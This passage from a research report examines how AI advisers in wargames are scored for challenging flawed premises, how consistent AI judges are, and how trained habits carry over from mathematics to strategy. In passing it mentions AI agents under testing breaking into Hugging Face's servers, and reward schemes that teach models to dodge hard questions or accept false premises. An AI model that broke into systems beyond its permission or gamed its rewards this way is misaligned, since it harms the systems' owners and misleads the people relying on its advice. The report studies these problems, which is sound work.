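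A copy that discriminates shows a wide gap between its rates of warranted challenges and false alarms, and the gap barely changes with difficulty, as in the separate-log rows. The graded-score copy also discriminates, with almost the same d′ at both levels of difficulty, but its threshold for objecting is much lower when the question is hard, as its payoffs predict. A copy that challenged 80 per cent of premises, sound or flawed, on easy and hard questions alike would show general suspicion, perhaps because it saw too many flawed exercises in training.

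Some results would count against the log. If false alarms rose with difficulty, the adviser would still be gaining something by objecting to hard exercises. If its answers were clearly worse than the acceptance copy's, its doubts might be affecting its plans. The twins test this more precisely. An in-premise answer assumes the ports are open in both versions, so the same plan should be best in both. If the adviser writes more timid plans for the flawed version, its doubts are affecting its answers.

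### A judge that disagrees with itself

All of these measures depend on judges, and an AI judge may change its verdict when it scores the same response again. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how often this happens in a tabletop exercise. The exercise covered the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripted players took seven roles, including the investigators and the regulator. Epstein used nine games of 42 actions each, 378 in all.

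A player proposes an action, lists points for and against it and states the odds that it will work. The adjudicator sets a target number and sometimes a modifier. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the target. Epstein kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the way the target was set:

| Method | Who sets the target |
|---|---|
| Rigid | A rulebook formula, based on the player's stated odds |
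| Semi-Rigid | An AI judge, which starts from the rulebook's number and may adjust it |
| Free | An AI judge, with no number to start from |
| Estimative | A panel of four AI judges from different developers, using their median view |

In one example, the player gives an action a 60 per cent chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, sets a target of 12 and adds nothing, so the same action fails.

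Epstein then had two of the judges rule on all the actions again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed between runs of the same judge.

| Judge | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Both judges were much more consistent when they had a number to start from. Leaving that number unchanged can't alone explain this, because Opus was the more consistent judge but kept the rulebook's target in only 16 per cent of its Semi-Rigid rulings, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini. Under the Free method, replacing one judge with the other changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes, while the judges' own inconsistency would account for 14.7 per cent. The remaining 3 points or so might be a real difference between the judges, but nine games are too few to be sure.

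The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279 because the reversals went both ways. Some of the exercise's published findings depended on very few rulings. The finding that the next generation of agents takes up its predecessors' work depended on 15, and the number of games that supported it changed under four of the six AI adjudicators and in every repeat run. A finding that depended on 190 rulings was more stable, holding in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run and failing in one game of one repeat.

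The judges' answers gave no useful warning that their rulings were unreliable. Panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the lowest confidence any of them reported was 0.56. Wide disagreement within the panel also didn't help to predict which rulings would differ from the rulebook.

The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein founded the consultancy that built the exercise. The repeat runs came six weeks after the first, so changes to the models may explain some of the differences. More fundamentally, the study measures only consistency. No human experts ruled on the same actions, so nobody knows which rulings were right. The rulebook is perfectly consistent, but it uses the player's own estimate of the odds, so it will always favour an overconfident player.

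### What this does to the scoring of challenges

Epstein's judges decided whether actions would succeed, not whether challenges were warranted, so the rates could be quite different for challenges. But the tasks are similar because in both, the judge reads a claim with its supporting reasons and decides whether to accept it, usually without a known answer.

A simple model shows how much damage an inconsistent judge could do. Suppose each verdict is wrong with probability e, at random. Two runs of the judge then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 15 per cent implies that about 8 per cent of verdicts are wrong, and a rate of 4 per cent implies about 2 per cent. If an adviser's true rate of false alarms or warranted challenges is x, the measured rate is

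e + (1 − 2e)x.

The less consistent judge would report a true false alarm rate of 5 per cent as about 12 per cent, and the steadier one would report it as 7 per cent. A true rate of warranted challenges of 70 per cent would barely change, to 67 or 69 per cent. Noise distorts the false alarm rate most because real false alarms are rare and the judge has many chances to record one by mistake. The judge's actual errors probably cluster in borderline cases. A judge with a consistent bias can also be wrong every time without disagreeing with itself, so a low disagreement rate doesn't show that its error rate, e, is low.

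For planted flaws, the researchers can give the judge something like the Semi-Rigid starting point. The answer key identifies the flaw, and the judge decides only whether the entry names it and gives a relevant reason. *WARBENCH* offers some evidence that this kind of structure improves accuracy as well as consistency. Li and colleagues had five models judge whether 27 military plans complied with the laws of war. On average, the models agreed with human experts in 88.9 per cent of cases when they used a checklist written by legal experts and 71.1 per cent when they used their own judgment. They wrongly condemned 6.2 per cent of lawful plans with the checklist and 20.0 per cent without it. The wrongful condemnation figures seem to rest on just 13 lawful plans, because every judge's rate is a multiple of one thirteenth, but all five judges did better with the checklist.

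An answer key can't credit a good challenge that its designers didn't foresee. Epstein proposes a way to test this problem on a medical evaluation. Researchers would plant legitimate behaviour that the scoring instructions don't mention, such as an honest refusal, and then make the instructions increasingly specific. Epstein expects the judges to agree with each other more but notice the planted behaviour less. Researchers in the four-scheme experiment therefore shouldn't automatically count challenges outside the key as false alarms. People should rule on a random sample of those challenges, because the judges' confidence is a poor guide to their errors.

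It would also help to have the judge score every response twice, so that the researchers could publish the disagreement rate and the number of verdicts behind each result. Without those figures, a difference of a few points between two schemes would be hard to interpret. The second scoring would take much less work than writing more exercises.

### What studies of models in wargames have recorded

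Researchers have put language models into wargames for several years, but they have mostly asked how aggressive, lawful or successful the models are. Several studies make the model choose from a fixed list of actions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that are now well out of date, using a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers recorded which of 21 actions each team chose. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

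In the second move of that game, the president used a new autonomous weapon regardless of what the team had recommended, and it misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. A player might well have wanted to dispute this premise as absurd, but the list of 21 actions had no option for doing so.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 played six nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose three of 30 actions per turn. The scores counted strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and estimated the civilian deaths those strikes would cause. The models also wrote private reasoning, which could have contained a challenge to the exercise's premises, but Drinkall only kept it for later research.

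The nuclear crisis games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) produced a much larger written record. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games and wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Payne analysed wins, escalation, forecast accuracy and how well signals matched actions. A model could express doubt about the scenario in its written assessments, and because Payne has put the results online, someone could search them for premise challenges without running a new game.

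*WGSR-Bench* (2025) uses 1,208 questions with set answers and also measures how often a model-based player wins games. Challenging a premise would presumably count as a wrong answer on the questions, and it would have no effect on who wins the games.

*WARBENCH* asks for written plans, so a model has room to object. Its rubric gives points for the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and protecting one's own troops. It gives none for noticing that something in the briefing is wrong, even though the researchers put contradictions into the briefings. When they replaced 40 per cent of the tactical facts with conflicting reports, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing 40 per cent of the information lowered it only to 0.74. According to Li and colleagues, the models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict.

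Two exercises from November 2025 depended on human assessment. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes one of them, a game about an Arctic crisis in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The attachés and outside experts on Russia judged whether its behaviour was plausible. The model had to give a short rationale for each move, but it tended to describe what the move achieved instead of why it chose that move. Wolfe recommends a "decision audit" on every turn, listing the alternatives the model considered and why it rejected them. The audit is the closest these studies come to a challenge log, although it would record doubts about options and not about premises.

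The other exercise tested models as umpires, assistants, players and scenario writers. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the AI told a coherent story when it played alone but made serious procedural mistakes. It followed the rules much better once the staff supplied them in a structured format. The account doesn't mention any challenges to the exercise's premises, and an assessment of rule compliance would tend to favour a model that raises none.

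These studies test finished models, so they couldn't show what a model learns from a scoring scheme, even if they recorded challenges to the premises. Payne asks a similar question, whether training on human feedback creates strategic blind spots. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ in their data, size and design as well as their rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one reward. To do that, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards.

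### From mathematics to strategy

Most of the training experiments so far use mathematics because the answers are easy to check. If the habits learned there carry over to strategy, organisers could train advisers on mathematics and keep their few good exercises for testing.

There is some evidence that such habits spread beyond the task used in training. In the Hallucination Tax experiments, refusal spread from mathematics to factual questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides similar evidence for acceptance. The researchers rewarded a model for staying faithful to supplied text, then tested it on a separate set of questions whose text contradicted what the model had learned about the world. The model followed the text substantially more often, although it had never trained on that set, and it lost only a little accuracy on its original task. The researchers intended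 this result, which is useful for a model that summarises documents. For an adviser, it suggests that a reward for accepting supplied statements can carry over to false ones.

Neither experiment involves strategy, and mathematics differs from it in several ways at once. To find out which difference matters, researchers could test mathematics-trained copies on a series of tasks that each add one change:

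| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Missing number | A price is absent from a word problem | Nothing |
| Convenient falsehood | The problem supplies an unsupported price | The flaw helps the solver |
| Checkable fact in a plan | The scenario and the chart give different channel depths | The setting is an exercise |
| Assumption about an actor | The ally will open its ports | Nobody can look up the answer |
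| Limit on options | "Send" or "don't send" | The premise isn't true or false |

If the copies did well up to the channel depths and then failed on the ports, their problem would be judging actors, and more practice with mathematics would probably not help. If they already failed on the unsupported price, they would have learned only to notice gaps. Exercises with checkable facts might then train them better than mathematics, since designers can still write a reliable answer key for such exercises.

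The ordering of the four schemes may carry over better than the size of the effects. The rejection scheme rewards avoiding hard questions in any subject, because the incentive depends on the chance of a good answer, not on the topic. But how many implausible allies an adviser notices depends on its knowledge of parliaments and treaties, which it can't learn from mathematics.

### From exercises to real advice

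An adviser that behaves well in exercises may behave differently in a real naval quarantine, partly because the first line of an exercise identifies it as one. The proper response also changes. In a real quarantine, nobody has stipulated that the ports will open, so the adviser should state any doubt that they will at the top of its advice.

Researchers could test for this by presenting the same facts in two ways. An exercise would tell players to assume the ports will open, while a staff briefing would include another ministry's report that they will. A good adviser would plan on the premise in the exercise and log its doubts, but openly question the report in the briefing. If the acceptance copy built its plan on the ministry's report without comment, its deference would have spread beyond exercises. The conflicting reports in *WARBENCH* resemble the briefing more than the exercise, since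 nobody told the models to accept either report. The models still tended to follow one and ignore the conflict.

The test should also vary time pressure. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline and a third of those with one. There were only 21 games, but changes this large suggest that an exercise without a deadline could be a poor guide to the advice a model gives when time is short.

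Past decisions offer more realistic material, because the documents exist and historians know which premises turned out to be false. But a model's training data may include the same history, in which case the model could report a known flaw without having detected it in the documents. Li and colleagues dealt with this by removing names and places from their historical scenarios and discarding any that a model appeared to recall. Even with those details removed, a model might easily recognise the 2002 intelligence on Iraq.

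The most convincing test would run alongside real planning. The adviser would receive the same papers as the staff, and its logs would stay sealed until the facts came out, so it couldn't influence the decision. Researchers could then check whether parliament did have to vote and whether the channel was 6 metres deep. They would learn much less about choices that an ally never had to make, and serious crises are so rare that results would take years to accumulate.
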